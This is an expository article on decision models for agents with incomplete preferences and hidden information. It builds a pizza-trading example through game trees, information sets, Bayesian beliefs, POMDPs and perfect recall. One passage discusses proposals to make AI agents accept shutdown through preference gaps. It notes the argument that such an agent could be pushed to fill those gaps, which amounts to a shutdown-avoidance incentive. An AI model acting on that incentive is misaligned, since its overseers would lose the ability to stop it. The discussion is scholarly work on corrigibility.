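# Modelling sequential decisions with hidden state and partially ordered outcomes

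## The question and the basic concepts

In a sequential decision problem, a single agent acts several times, and the outcome depends on all of its actions together and usually also on chance. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists model such problems formally to work out which courses of action make sense. The standard models assume that the agent can rank all possible outcomes from worst to best. Many agents, including people, seem unable to do that, and most of them also act without seeing everything that affects the outcome. A model that allows for both limits takes some care to build, but without one it is hard to settle the ongoing dispute about whether capable agents must have complete rankings.

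### A pizza trade

A small example comes from Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), an essay by two AI alignment researchers who imagine having to share one pizza. Both think plain cheese the worst topping and sausage the best. They disagree about the rest, and they put numbers on their tastes:

| Topping | Wentworth | Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom (A) | 2 | 1 |
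| Pepperoni (A+) | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy (B) | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

The pair then get a few offers, say three, each to swap their current pizza for one with a random topping. They accept only if both like the new pizza better. We can treat the pair as one agent. When it has mushroom, it accepts pepperoni but turns down anchovy, because Wentworth vetoes that swap. When it has anchovy, it turns down both mushroom and pepperoni, because Lorell vetoes those swaps. So the agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has no preference between anchovy and either of the other two.

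The agent's lack of preference between mushroom and anchovy does not mean that it likes them equally. If it did, the agent would prefer anything better than mushroom to anchovy. But it prefers pepperoni to mushroom and does not prefer pepperoni to anchovy. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, in which A+ is a slightly improved version of A, yet the agent still does not prefer it to the alternative.

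Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, build the same test into their definition of equal value. Two things X and Y are equal when neither is better than the other and every third thing Z is better than X exactly when it is better than Y, and worse than X exactly when it is worse than Y. Mushroom and anchovy fail this test when Z is pepperoni. A single person's preferences can show the same pattern, with no veto involved. In their everyday example, someone has no preference between bowling and a picnic, then learns that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. The picnic is now slightly worse than it was at the old fare, but it seems odd to insist that this person must now go bowling.

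In ordinary speech, an agent with no preference between two options is "indifferent". Decision theorists use the word only when the agent holds the options to be equally good. If the agent neither prefers one option nor holds them equal, the options are incomparable. Some authors call this a "preferential gap", and philosophers often use the word "incommensurable".

Perhaps the agent does have a ranking but hasn't worked it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists this as one of four philosophical accounts of such cases. On this account, incomparability becomes a kind of uncertainty, and one can put a probability on each possible ranking and maximise expected utility. Other philosophers hold that it is vague which option is better, that no comparison exists, or that the options stand in a fourth relation called parity. A modeller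 doesn't have to decide which account is true of people, but does have to say which kind of case the model describes. The agent could find out whether the next trader has a sausage pizza, but if anchovy and mushroom really are incomparable, there is no fact to find out about which is better.

### Outcomes, lotteries and chance

An outcome is what the agent has when the problem ends. In the example, it is the pizza the agent holds after the last offer. The pizzas it held earlier would be part of the outcome only if the agent cared about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most contemporary authors include in an outcome's description every fact that matters to the decision-maker, so if an agent minds losing a penny on a swap, the outcomes must include that loss.

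Preferences over outcomes are defined by one relation, "at least as good as". If X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as X, the agent is indifferent between them. If only one of these holds, the agent has a strict preference. If neither holds, X and Y are incomparable. A partial order is a ranking that allows incomparable pairs. It must still be transitive, so an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. In the pizza ranking, sausage is at the top, cheese is at the bottom, pepperoni is above mushroom, and anchovy is incomparable with at least some of the others.

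A completion of a partial order keeps every strict preference and decides how the remaining pairs compare. Here, only anchovy's position is undecided. Leaving ties aside, there are three completions. Putting anchovy below mushroom gives Wentworth's ranking, and putting it above pepperoni gives Lorell's. Putting it between mushroom and pepperoni gives a ranking that neither of them holds.

Since luck enters, the agent has to compare lotteries as well as outcomes. A lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Given a utility function *u*, which assigns a number to each outcome, the expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers weighted by probability:

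EU = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ)

By the table, a lottery with an even chance of mushroom or pepperoni is worth 2.5 to Wentworth and 1.5 to Lorell, while anchovy is worth 1 and 3. Wentworth prefers the lottery and Lorell prefers anchovy, so if the pair need unanimity here too, the two options are incomparable. An agent with gaps in its ranking can still compare many lotteries. For example, a lottery with a three-quarters chance of sausage and a one-quarter chance of mushroom is worth 3.5 to Wentworth and 3.25 to Lorell, so both prefer it to anchovy.

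Because the problem has only one agent, it is a game against chance. The agent moves, chance moves by producing an offer, and the agent moves again. LaValle's *Basic Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, treats chance as a second decision-maker called nature. LaValle says that nature is usually a fiction, with no interests or intelligence, and is a convenient way to model uncertainty. Treating chance as a player also means we can draw a one-person problem using the trees that game theorists draw for several players.

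The borrowing leaves out a real opponent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, decision theory deals with "moves of nature", whereas in game theory other deliberating agents help determine the result. A trader who chose each offer to exploit the agent would be a second player, but one whose offers follow fixed probabilities is part of chance. A chance move is a case of what Kelly, writing on games of chance, calls risk, where the player knows the probabilities of nature's response, rather than uncertainty, where the player does not.

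### The four axioms

Why should an agent maximise the expected value of anything? The usual answer rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, published in the 1940s. It has four axioms about preferences between lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
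- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in the ranking, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two is better.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperature. If the preferences violate any of the axioms, no such function exists.

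The pizza agent violates completeness, the axiom at issue here. Treating mushroom and anchovy as equally good, and likewise anchovy and pepperoni, would not fix this, because transitivity would then make mushroom and pepperoni equally good, and the agent prefers pepperoni. Assigning utilities leads to the same contradiction, since mushroom and anchovy would need the same utility, as would anchovy and pepperoni, and pepperoni's utility would then be no higher than mushroom's.

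Doubts about completeness are old. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does without the axiom. In Aumann's theory, a utility function still gives the preferred lottery the higher expected value whenever the agent has a strict preference, but a higher expected value does not imply a strict preference. Wentworth's column in the table is such a function for the pair. It correctly ranks pepperoni above mushroom, but it also ranks pepperoni above anchovy, which the pair do not. Economists still study incomplete preferences, and *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) introduces measures of how incomplete an agent's preferences are. Bales and colleagues add a more practical doubt, that a finite mind can hardly keep coherent preferences over infinitely many possible outcomes.

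The forum essay *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) instead argues against independence and calls the other three axioms "relatively uncontroversial".

### The claim in dispute

Axioms are easy to reject if breaking them has no bad consequences. This is why people are interested in the stronger claim that an agent must follow a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximising utility. A strategy is a rule that gives an action for every situation in which the agent may have to act. Roughly, a strategy is dominated if another available strategy does better according to the agent's own preferences. "Does better" can be defined precisely in several ways, which do not always give the same result.

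In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017), a writer and researcher on AI risk, gives the standard illustration, also with pizza. Someone prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion. Holding mushroom, they pay a penny to get pineapple, swap the pineapple for onion, and swap the onion for mushroom. They end up with the slice they began with and one penny less, so they would have done better not to trade. Yudkowsky then says that not being viewable as an expected utility maximiser "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies". He concedes in a footnote that he offers only intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not proofs. His example also relies on circular preferences, which the pizza pair do not have, so it has no bearing on completeness.

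The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for a version of this claim in 2007. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry in an online reference work, gives a general version, that an agent must be executing dominated strategies if no consistent overall ranking fits its behaviour. Wentworth and Lorell apply the idea to incomplete preferences and summarise it as "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization". Wentworth had published the opposite view four years earlier, using the same mushroom and anchovy example, and changed his mind after an argument with another researcher.

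Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, denies that any theorem establishes the claim. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, denies the claim itself and tries to prove that an agent can keep its gaps and still avoid dominated strategies. The dispute matters to both sides because Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI agents that willingly shut down when someone presses a button. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, such an agent has an incentive to fill in the gaps that the design relies on. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) contains the result that deferring to a rational party's decision is never a dominated choice once the machine may treat options as incomparable.

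People can misunderstand each other about this claim because two of its words are ambiguous. "Must" could mean that the agent's preferences force it into a loss, or only that they permit one, in which case the agent might avoid the loss by choosing carefully. "Represent" could apply to preferences or to behaviour. Suppose the pizza agent, holding mushroom, turns down anchovy and then accepts pepperoni. An onlooker could take it for a utility maximiser that ranks anchovy lowest, although no utility function captures its actual preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) makes the general point that any history of behaviour fits some utility function, namely one that rates that history above all others. If outcomes may include whole histories and any utility function is allowed, no observed behaviour could count against utility maximisation.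 A test therefore has to specify what the agent cares about before anyone observes its behaviour.

### What a test needs

A model also has to specify what the agent knows. Wentworth and Lorell say they are unsure of the best setting for their argument, and several of their doubts concern the agent's knowledge. Suppose that each offer names both pizzas, as in "my sausage for your mushroom", and that the town is full of vegetarians who want to trade away sausage pizzas. Mushroom is then worth holding for a later trade, whether or not the agent likes eating it. Its trading value depends on the number of offers left and the number of vegetarians, and the agent may not know the latter. An agent that looks only one swap ahead will miss the opportunity. If Wentworth and Lorell disagree about the vegetarians, no single set of probabilities describes what the pair believe.

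Memory also matters, because an agent can swap pepperoni for anchovy, and later anchovy for mushroom, without going against a preference at either step, yet end up with a pizza it likes less than its first. If it remembers the pepperoni, it can refuse the second swap. If it has forgotten, a model that lets it refuse for that reason uses information the agent does not have.

A tree makes all of this explicit. Petersen's trees have choice nodes, where the agent picks what comes next, natural nodes, where chance does, and terminal nodes, which fix the outcome. The modeller first draws the tree and marks what the agent observes and what stays hidden. The modeller then defines the agent's strategies and checks what it remembers, since a strategy can use only the information that the agent still has. Next, the modeller specifies the ranking of outcomes, including which pairs are left unranked,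 and a rule for when one strategy is better than another under that ranking. The modeller can then compute which strategies are undominated, and ask how the agent should choose among them and stick to its choice as the offers arrive. The modeller can also test the claim about utility maximisers inside the model, where the preferences are specified. Testing it on real systems, including language models, is harder because an observer has only their behaviour as evidence.

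## Writing down the hidden state, chance moves and observations

An agent holds a mushroom pizza (A), and a trader offers to swap it for anchovy (B). If the agent keeps the mushroom, the problem ends. If it swaps, a second trader may come by and offer pepperoni (A+) for the anchovy, which the agent can accept or refuse. The second trader comes with probability 0.5. Before answering the first trader, the agent checks a board for a notice that the second trader is coming. The notice is there on 80% of the days when he comes and on 20% of the days when he doesn't.

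This simplifies the problem in *Why Not Subagents?* and lets the agent accept or refuse any offer. Wentworth and Lorell's pair accept a swap exactly when both prefer the new pizza, so their setup already includes a rule for acting. A model for comparing strategies has to allow all of them, including the ones that look unwise.

### From the story to a tree

The modeller first lists the hidden facts, those that affect the outcome but that the agent does not see when it acts. The only one here is whether the second trader will come. The notice is not hidden, because the agent sees the board before it does anything, but it still depends on chance and so needs a chance move.

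The modeller next puts the moves in an order that preserves the order in which the agent learns things, which may differ from the order in which they happen. The second trader might make up his mind at breakfast or an hour after the first swap, but the agent finds out at the same point either way. The modeller can therefore put this chance move at the very start or just before the agent learns the result, unless the agent's action affects the event. If hearing about the swap made the second trader more likely to come, his move would have to come after the swap.

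The modeller then marks what the agent has observed at each point where it acts. Seeing nothing is also an observation, since an agent that looks at a blank board has learned something about the second trader. Finally, the modeller assigns an outcome to each way the story can end. Here, the outcome is the pizza the agent is left with.

If the second trader's move goes first, these steps produce the following tree:

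```
Chance: does the second trader come?
├─ yes (0.5): Chance: is there a notice?
│   ├─ notice (0.8):     I1  keep → A
│   │                        swap → I3  keep → B
│   │                                   swap → A+
│   └─ no notice (0.2):  I2  keep → A
│                            swap → I4  keep → B
│                                       swap → A+
└─ no (0.5): Chance: is there a notice?
    ├─ notice (0.2):     I1  keep → A
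    │                        swap → B
    └─ no notice (0.8):  I2  keep → A
                             swap → B
```

The tree has three chance nodes, six choice nodes and ten terminal nodes. The labels I1 to I4 mark the information sets. I1 contains two nodes, because an agent that has seen the notice still does not know whether the second trader is coming. I2 also contains two nodes, because an agent that has seen the blank board does not know this either. I3 and I4 contain one node each, because the agent can see the second trader and remembers whether there was a notice.

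Such a tree consists of a set of histories, a rule for whether the agent or chance moves after each one, a probability for every branch at a chance node, a division of the agent's choice nodes into information sets, and a payoff or outcome at each end. Game theorists usually use a number, the player's payoff. A modeller who does not want to assume a full ranking of outcomes attaches the outcome itself and leaves the ranking for later.

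### Mistakes with information sets

All the nodes in an information set must offer the same actions, because otherwise the agent could tell the nodes apart by looking at its options. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) includes this condition in its definition of a tree.

The rule is easy to break. Suppose a modeller decides that an agent holding anchovy does not know whether the second trader has come, and so puts the node where he has come and the node where he hasn't in the same information set. At the first node the agent can keep or swap, but at the second it can only keep. If the agent would see him arrive, the nodes belong in separate information sets. If it cannot see him, both nodes need the same actions, such as "go to the market" and "stay at home", and going to the market achieves nothing on days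 when he isn't there.

LaValle (2020), in *Information States in Game Trees*, describes a stranger case in which a player cannot tell a choice node from a terminal node, and so may not know that the game is over. The pizza agent would be in this position if it were still waiting with its anchovy after the second trader had decided to stay at home. Most models avoid the problem with the assumption that players know when it is their turn. Here, a closing time that the agent can observe would be enough to avoid it.

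Leaving out the information sets altogether is a worse mistake, because "swap if the second trader is coming, and otherwise keep" would then count as a strategy, even though no agent in this story could follow it.

### Computing the beliefs

A belief gives a probability to each node in the agent's information set. To find it, multiply the chance probabilities along the path to each node:

| | Trader comes | Trader does not come | Total |
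|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.5 |
| No notice | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 |

We then divide each entry by its row total, which is Bayes' rule. At I1 the agent assigns probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 to the second trader coming, and at I2 it assigns 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. At I3 and I4 it can see him, so the probability is 1.

Morrill, Greenwald and Bowling (2021) show in *The Partially Observable History Process* that this calculation does not depend on the agent's own strategy if the agent has perfect recall, meaning that it never forgets what it observed or did. The strategy multiplies the probability of every history in an information set by the same factor, which cancels. The modeller can therefore calculate the beliefs before working out what the agent should do.

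The belief after a notice equals the notice's accuracy only because the second trader comes half the time. If he came on one day in ten, the agent's belief after the same notice would be 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. A model also needs both of the notice's error rates, because overall accuracy doesn't determine the beliefs. If the trader comes half the time and the notice is always there when he comes, but also there on 40% of the days when he doesn't, it is still right 80% of the time. The belief is then about 0.71 after a notice and 0 after a blank board.

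### Hammond's tree

The trees in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* come from the economist Peter Hammond and have no information sets. Petersen lists eight parts: the set of nodes, its three subsets (choice, natural and terminal nodes), a function giving each node's immediate successors, the initial node, a function giving the states of the world that remain possible at each node, and a function giving the consequence at each terminal node.

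The agent always knows which node it is at. To hide something from the agent, the modeller delays the chance move until the agent learns the result. In the pizza problem, chance first decides whether there is a notice, with probability 0.5. The agent then keeps or swaps. A second chance move happens only if the agent swaps. It decides whether the second trader comes, with probability 0.8 after a notice and 0.2 after a blank board. This tree has fifteen nodes instead of nineteen, and its four choice nodes correspond to the four information sets. The modeller must apply Bayes' rule before drawing the tree, because the updated beliefs are the probabilities on its branches.

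*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) divides Petersen's natural nodes into chance nodes and event nodes. At a chance node, every branch has a given probability above zero. An event node has no given probabilities and splits the states that were still possible into separate groups, one for each branch. An action never changes which states are possible. If the second trader's arrival is an event and the agent keeps its mushroom, "he comes" and "he does not" are both still possible when the problem ends, and the agent never finds out which is true. Hammond therefore lets a terminal node carry a separate consequence for each remaining state, which in this example is the mushroom in both states.

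Hammond uses these trees to argue that rational preferences must be complete, while Petersen uses them to defend incomplete preferences. Both can use them because the trees don't include a ranking of the consequences.

A model can also put all of the chance at the start. Rapsch (2024), in *Decision making in stochastic extensive form I*, replaces nature's moves with a single lottery that picks one tree out of a "forest". The agent then gradually learns which tree it is in. The pizza forest has four trees, one for each cell of the belief table, with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Rapsch developed this approach for problems in continuous time, where random noise can change at every instant and is hard to treat as a series of moves. In a problem this small, the forest is mainly useful for comparing two strategies scenario by scenario.

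### The Markov model

Researchers in robotics and machine learning usually describe such problems without a tree. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, start with the example of a robot that navigates an office building but sometimes moves too far or mistakes a corridor for a corner. Their model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action.

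A POMDP has six parts: states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards, observations and observation probabilities. The rewards are numbers that the agent tries to maximise in total, which is just the assumption in dispute here. They are easy to remove. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, define the POMDP without them and add a reward function only when the goal calls for one. For the pizza agent, final states labelled with outcomes can take their place:

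| Part | In the pizza problem |
|---|---|
| States | Trader coming or not, before looking at the board (2); the same after looking (2); second trader present (1); finished with A, B or A+ (3) |
| Actions | Look, keep, swap |
| Transitions | Looking leaves the trader's plans unchanged. After looking, "keep" leads to A, and "swap" leads to "second trader present" if he is coming and to B if not. With him present, "keep" leads to B and "swap" to A+ |
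| Observations | Notice, no notice, second trader present, finished |
| Observation probabilities | After looking: notice with probability 0.8 if he is coming and 0.2 if not. The other observations are certain |
| Starting belief | 0.5 coming, 0.5 not coming |

"Look" is an action because, in this version of the model, an observation always follows an action. It adds no real choice, since it is the only action available at that point.

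The agent carries a belief *b*, which gives a probability *b*(*s*) to each state *s*. After taking action *a* and observing *o*, its new belief in state *s′* is

*b′*(*s′*) = *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*) × Σₛ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *b*(*s*) / Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*)

*T* is the probability of moving from *s* to *s′*, and *O* is the probability of observing *o* on arrival. The sum is the probability of being in *s′* before taking the observation into account. Multiplying by *O* weights this by how likely the observation is in *s′*, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the notice, this gives 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8, as before.

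The formula becomes more useful when the state changes and the agent must update its beliefs repeatedly. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row and a goal in the third. The other three squares look identical, and the agent starts with a belief of one third in each of them. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. A wall at either end stops it from going further. If it does not see the goal after one move, its beliefs in squares 1, 2 and 4 are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. If it still does not see the goal after a second move east, they are 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly sure that it is at the eastern end, even though it saw the same thing after both moves.

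A good choice can depend on how uncertain the agent is, so Kaelbling and colleagues reject the seemingly simpler approach of acting on the most likely state. A pizza agent that treated a notice as certain would ignore the one-in-five chance of being stuck with anchovy.

Their model also does not distinguish acting to change the world from acting to learn about it. For example, swapping mushroom for anchovy changes the pizza and is the only way to find out whether the second trader comes.

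### Converting one into the other

The modeller turns a POMDP into a tree by "unrolling" it. The tree starts with a chance node for the starting belief. The modeller adds a branch for every action the agent can take, then chance branches for every state and observation that can follow, and repeats this until each path reaches a final state. The modeller then puts two histories in the same information set if the agent has taken the same actions and made the same observations in both. For the pizza problem, this gives the nineteen-node tree above, once the modeller drops the forced "look".

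Going the other way, the modeller can make every node a state and let the agent observe the name of the information set it has reached. Kovařík and colleagues prove that both directions work for a broader class of models with several players. Unrolling always gives a tree with perfect recall, and any tree with perfect recall can come from unrolling if its nodes can be assigned times so that all nodes in an information set share the same time. Observations in their basic model contain no noise, so they represent a noisy signal by adding a hidden variable to the state. Here, that variable would record whether there is a notice on the board.

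A state for every node is wasteful, so the modeller then merges states from which the same things can happen. This reduces the pizza tree's nineteen nodes to the eight states in the table. The reduction is much larger in longer problems. Suppose the agent is offered a pizza with a random one of five toppings in each of ten rounds, and can accept or refuse it. The tree has ten branches per round, so it has ten billion ends. A Markov model needs to record only the current pizza, the pizza on offer and the round, which takes at most 255 states, including the five final ones.

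Merging has a drawback when some outcomes are incomparable. The POMDP represents the second trader's arrival as one state, whether or not there was a notice, so it combines information sets I3 and I4. This is harmless for an agent that maximises expected reward. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that the belief summarises everything useful in the past, so remembering more could not raise the expected reward. The pizza agent has no such reward. It might always accept the first swap, then take pepperoni if there was a notice and keep its anchovy if there was not. It would then get pepperoni with probability 0.4 and anchovy with probability 0.6. A strategy that depends only on the belief cannot produce this lottery without randomising. It is safer to keep the two information sets separate until the modeller has settled how the agent compares lotteries.

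A tree is therefore easier to use for a short problem in which the exact history may matter, and it shows at a glance what the agent knows. A POMDP is easier when the problem is long and the same situations recur.

### What counts as an outcome

If the outcome is the final pizza, the ten ends of the tree lead to only three outcomes, which gives three pairs to compare. If the outcome is the whole history, there are ten outcomes and forty-five pairs, and a ranking of pizzas doesn't settle many of them. At the extreme, when whole histories are outcomes, no behaviour can count as evidence against utility maximisation.

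The choice of what counts as an outcome can decide whether the agent has made a mistake. Hammond gives an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A car costs $2,134.56, or $2,228.41 with a radio fitted, and the extra $93.85 looks so small next to the price of the car that the buyer is inclined to pay it. But he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car, and when he notices this, he concludes that his first inclination was a mistake. His conclusion depends on defining the outcome as what he ends up with (a car, a radio and less money), which is the same whenever he buys the radio. If buying the two together counted as a different outcome from buying them separately, he could be willing to pay for the radio in the first case and not the second without making a mistake.

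Sometimes the history should count as part of the outcome. Hammond notes that in some theories regret is in effect part of the consequence. If the pizza agent would hate to learn, after keeping its mushroom, that the second trader had come, the model needs two mushroom outcomes, one with the bad news and one without. It also needs an observation from which the agent learns the news.

The outcome should not include a pizza's trading value, which depends on the offers still to come. In the pizza tree, anchovy is a way to get pepperoni only while the second trader may still come. The branches already represent this value, so adding it to the outcome would count it twice.

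### Whether the agent knows about later offers

In the tree above, the agent knows that a second trader may come. If it knew he would come, the chance move would disappear, and swapping would give it a choice between anchovy and pepperoni. If it had never thought of him, its tree would end after the first swap, with mushroom on one branch and anchovy on the other.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* distinguishes uncertainty about the tree from unawareness of a possibility. If an agent is unsure what the tree looks like but can assign probabilities to the possibilities, the modeller can use an ordinary tree with more natural nodes. An agent assigns no probability to a possibility it is unaware of, so the modeller needs a smaller tree for what the agent sees now and a larger one for what it discovers.

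The difference matters even when a second trader is certain to come. An agent that knows this can see that swapping twice gets it pepperoni, which it prefers to mushroom. An unaware agent sees only mushroom and anchovy, which it cannot compare, and may keep the mushroom. If it does and then learns about the second trader, it will find that it could have done better. Petersen attributes this to the lack of awareness rather than the incomplete preferences, since an agent with complete preferences that was indifferent between mushroom and anchovy could make the same choice and regret it too. A fair test of incomplete preferences therefore has to give the same tree to agents with complete and incomplete preferences.

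### Where the probabilities come from

The story gives the figure of 0.5, but a modeller often has only an estimate, or none at all. Badings and colleagues distinguish uncertainty due to lack of knowledge from randomness that more data cannot remove. Their example of lack of knowledge is a car whose mass lies somewhere between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. Without more information, a modeller has no reason to treat one mass in that range as more likely than another.

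One way to model this is to replace a probability with an interval. If the agent knows only that the second trader comes with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and still trusts the 80% figure, its belief lies between about 0.63 and 0.90 after a notice and between about 0.10 and 0.37 after a blank board. Badings and colleagues say a common goal for such models is to choose the strategy with the highest worst-case expected reward. That rule requires a number for each strategy in each case, and an agent that cannot compare anchovy with pepperoni may be unable to say which case is worst.

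Intervals also mean that the agent may be unable to choose because it lacks a definite belief, as well as because it lacks a full ranking. Petersen uses a representation theorem that allows for both, but works with precise beliefs to simplify the analysis. The pizza problem also uses precise beliefs, so if the agent can't compare two options, the only cause is its incomplete ranking.

The pizza problem gives the second trader a fixed 0.5 chance of coming, which assumes that his plans do not depend on what the agent would do if he came. If he were good at judging people and stayed at home whenever he expected a refusal, the chance of his coming would depend on the agent's strategy at I3 and I4. Petersen calls the ordinary case, where the chance does not depend on the agent's strategy, "plan-independent probabilities" and proves some results only for that case.

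## Defining strategies and checking what the agent remembers

A strategy in the pizza problem specifies whether to swap the mushroom pizza for anchovy after a notice (I1) and after a blank board (I2), and whether to accept pepperoni from the second trader in each of these cases (I3 and I4). Formally, a strategy is a function *s* that assigns to each information set *I* an action *s*(*I*) available there. With two actions at each of four information sets, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 strategies.

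A strategy maps information sets, not nodes, to actions, so the agent must act the same way at all nodes it cannot tell apart. A strategy therefore cannot depend on the hidden state. The tree has six choice nodes, so there are 2⁶ = 64 functions from nodes to actions. Under one of these, the agent would swap only on days when the second trader is coming, and would end up with pepperoni half the time and mushroom half the time. None of the 16 real strategies produces that lottery, because an agent that swaps in the hope of pepperoni always risks ending up with anchovy. Judging the agent against that lottery would mean blaming it for not knowing something it could not find out.

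A strategy also includes actions for situations that the agent will never reach by following it. An agent that keeps its mushroom after a notice never gets to I3, but its strategy still contains an action for I3. Game theorists define strategies this way because, to judge whether keeping the mushroom was sensible, we need to know what the agent would have done after swapping. When we only want to compare results, we can treat strategies that differ only in unreached situations as the same. After each signal, the agent can keep the mushroom (K), swap and hold on to the anchovy (H), or swap and trade on for pepperoni if the second trader comes (X). That leaves nine strategies that differ in effect. We write each as two letters, the first for the response to a notice and the second for the response to a blank board.

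### The nine lotteries

Each signal appears half the time. After a notice, K adds 0.5 to the probability of mushroom, H adds 0.5 to that of anchovy, and X adds 0.4 to pepperoni and 0.1 to anchovy. After a blank board, K and H add the same amounts as before, but X adds only 0.1 to pepperoni and 0.4 to anchovy. Adding the two halves gives the following lotteries:

| Strategy | Mushroom (A) | Anchovy (B) | Pepperoni (A+) |
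|---|---|---|---|
| KK | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| KH | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| KX | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| HK | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| HH | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| HX | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| XK | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| XH | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| XX | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

KK stands for four of the original 16 strategies, since the actions at I3 and I4 make no difference to it. KH, KX, HK and XK stand for two each, and the other four stand for one each.

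The nine strategies give only eight lotteries, because KH and HK give the same lottery even though they never give the same pizza on the same day. Whether the difference between KH and HK matters depends on how the agent compares strategies. XK and KX differ only in how they divide half of the probability between pepperoni and anchovy, which the agent cannot compare, even though XK looks like the sensible way to use the notice and KX looks like the reverse.

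### What an action may depend on

An agent that remembers everything can base its action on its record, which is all of its observations and actions so far. The history also includes the chance moves that the agent has not seen. In the pizza tree, each information set corresponds to one record. The number of records grows rapidly in longer problems. In the ten-round problem with five toppings, there are five billion possible records by the last decision, so a modeller may want the strategy to depend only on the current pizza, the pizza on offer and the round.

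The pizza problem is small enough to show exactly what each restriction costs:

| The action may depend on | Information states | Functions | Strategies that differ in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full history, including the hidden state (not allowed) | 6 | 64 | 36 |
| The agent's own record | 4 | 16 | 9 |
| The belief about the current state | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Only whether the second trader is present | 2 | 4 | 3 |

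A strategy based on the belief must do the same thing at I3 and I4, which rules out HX and XH. An agent that has forgotten the board by the time the first trader asks can only follow KK, HH or XX.

*Information Compression in Dynamic Games* (Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis, 2024) reviews when a single agent can act on a summary of its record and do as well as with the full record. In a Markov model, the current state is enough if the agent sees all of it, and the agent's belief about the state is enough if it sees only part. For other problems, control theorists have looked since the 1960s for a "sufficient statistic" or "information state" that could take the belief's place. A summary qualifies if, given the summary and the agent's next action, the rest of the record does not help predict either the reward or the next summary.

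These results concern the highest expected reward. For an agent without a full ranking of outcomes, a safe summary must keep every lottery available, and the belief does so only if the agent can randomise. For example, the agent can match the lottery of XH if it always swaps and then accepts pepperoni with probability 0.8, but it then sometimes gets pepperoni on days with a blank board, which never happens with XH. A rule for choosing between incomparable options may also depend on which pizzas the agent has already given up, which the belief does not include.

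### Testing for perfect recall

To test whether an agent never forgets what it observed or did, take any choice node *h* and follow the path from the start of the tree to *h*. List the information sets the agent has passed through on the way, in order, with the action it took at each. Call this list seq(*h*). The agent has perfect recall if

seq(*h*) = seq(*h′*) for every pair of nodes *h* and *h′* in the same information set.

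An agent with a complete memory could tell two nodes apart if their lists differed, so the nodes would not belong in the same information set. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) and most other recent work on forgetting use this definition. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites a proof by the economist Klaus Ritzberger that the definition is equivalent to three conditions together: the agent never forgets what it did, it never forgets what it knew, and past, present and future have an unambiguous meaning for it.

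The definition gives a simple way to check a tree:

1. Write seq(*h*) next to every choice node.
2. Compare the lists within each information set. If they are all the same, the agent has perfect recall.
3. If they are not, either accept that the model describes a forgetful agent or split the information set into groups of nodes with the same list.

Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* that one pass is enough, without repeating the check, even though splitting changes the names of the information sets in later lists. They also prove that the result is the coarsest possible repair, meaning that it restores the agent's memory and gives it no other information.

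The pizza tree passes because both nodes in I1 have an empty list, as do both nodes in I2, and I3 and I4 have only one node each. If the agent forgot the notice after the first swap, I3 and I4 would merge into one information set, J. One node in J would have the list "I1, swap" and the other "I2, swap", so the tree would fail. Step 3 would then split J back into I3 and I4.

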